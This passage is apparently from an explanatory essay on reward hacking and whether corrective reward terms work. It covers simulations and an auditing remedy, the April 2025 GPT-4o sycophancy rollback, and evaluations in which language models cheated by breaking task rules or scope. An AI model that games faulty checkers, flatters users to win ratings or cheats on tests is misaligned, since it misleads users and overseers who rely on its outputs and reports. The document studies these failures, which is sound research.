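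This also covers gradient regularisation. If a checker accepts everything, the average reward is always 1 and its gradient is always zero, so the penalty has no effect however many answers are wrong. In one of their simulations, with a small neural network, the hack rate rose under gradient regularisation just as it did without a correction. This is consistent with the results of Ackermann and colleagues, since a method with no general guarantee can still work well on particular tasks. It is also consistent with the inequality in *Correlated Proxies*, which assumes a known positive correlation between the stated and true rewards. That correlation gives information about the true reward and rules out many of the worlds in which the penalty would fail.

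The result also depends on where training starts. In another simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of hacks among the answers the checker accepted at the beginning. Training improved correctness when the share was 10% and reduced it throughout when the share was 50%. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, so a designer who checked early would have approved a reward that later did harm.

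Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers to check whether they are correct. The training system then lowers the probability of the known hacks, and removes the part of that adjustment that would slow the growth in accepted answers. They tested this on a small language model that had to rewrite a string of digits while the checker looked only at the last two. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the test answers, but only 2.2% were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

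A few honest audits thus worked far better than a restraint that added no information. But the task was tiny and had exact answers, and the auditors made no mistakes. The guarantee also requires the audits to outweigh the pressure from the faulty reward throughout training, and audits that oppose hacking early on may stop doing so as the model changes.

### Evidence from deployed systems

In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, other additions to the reward made a correction less effective. OpenAI believes that the new signal from users' ratings and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

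This can happen even if nobody lowers the original weight. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 5 and 9. The honest answer wins on the main signal alone. If the ratings are added with weight w, the totals are 8 + 5w and 6 + 9w, so the flattering answer wins whenever w is above 0.5.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. The user trials used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so they partly repeated the signal that had helped cause the fault. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It finished the rollout on April 25 and three days later began restoring the previous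 version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI then promised to correct the harm that users had just noticed by changing the model's training and standing instructions to steer it explicitly away from flattery.

Unlike the simulations, this case involved a real product and real users. But it is a single case, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed one change at a time, so the account can't establish how much the ratings contributed.

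Recommender systems have had the same problem for longer. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work on how YouTube gave too much weight to watch time, at the expense of users' satisfaction. The natural correction is to add a term for satisfaction or quality alongside engagement. But a company has to estimate satisfaction from something like survey answers or ratings, and the system can learn to optimise that estimate too. GPT-4o's thumbs-up signal was a term of this kind. The YouTube case is evidence that engagement alone is a poor objective, but it doesn't show how well a satisfaction term holds up as recommenders improve.

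Stronger AI systems may not always exploit their objectives more. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied whether language models cheated in tests of hacking skill by breaking the rules of the task or going outside its scope. Every model in the analysis tried to cheat some of the time, but the rate didn't clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI concludes that the way developers train a model matters a great deal. It adds that a more capable model could do more damage, or hide its cheating better, even at the same rate.

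These results are compatible with those of Pan and colleagues, who changed an agent's size but kept its reward the same. Developers change the reward, data and safety training along with the model's size, so better corrections may be offsetting greater capability. Gray Swan's December 2026 tracker found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for the same Claude model on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety. The rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and neither test isolates the effect of any particular corrective term.
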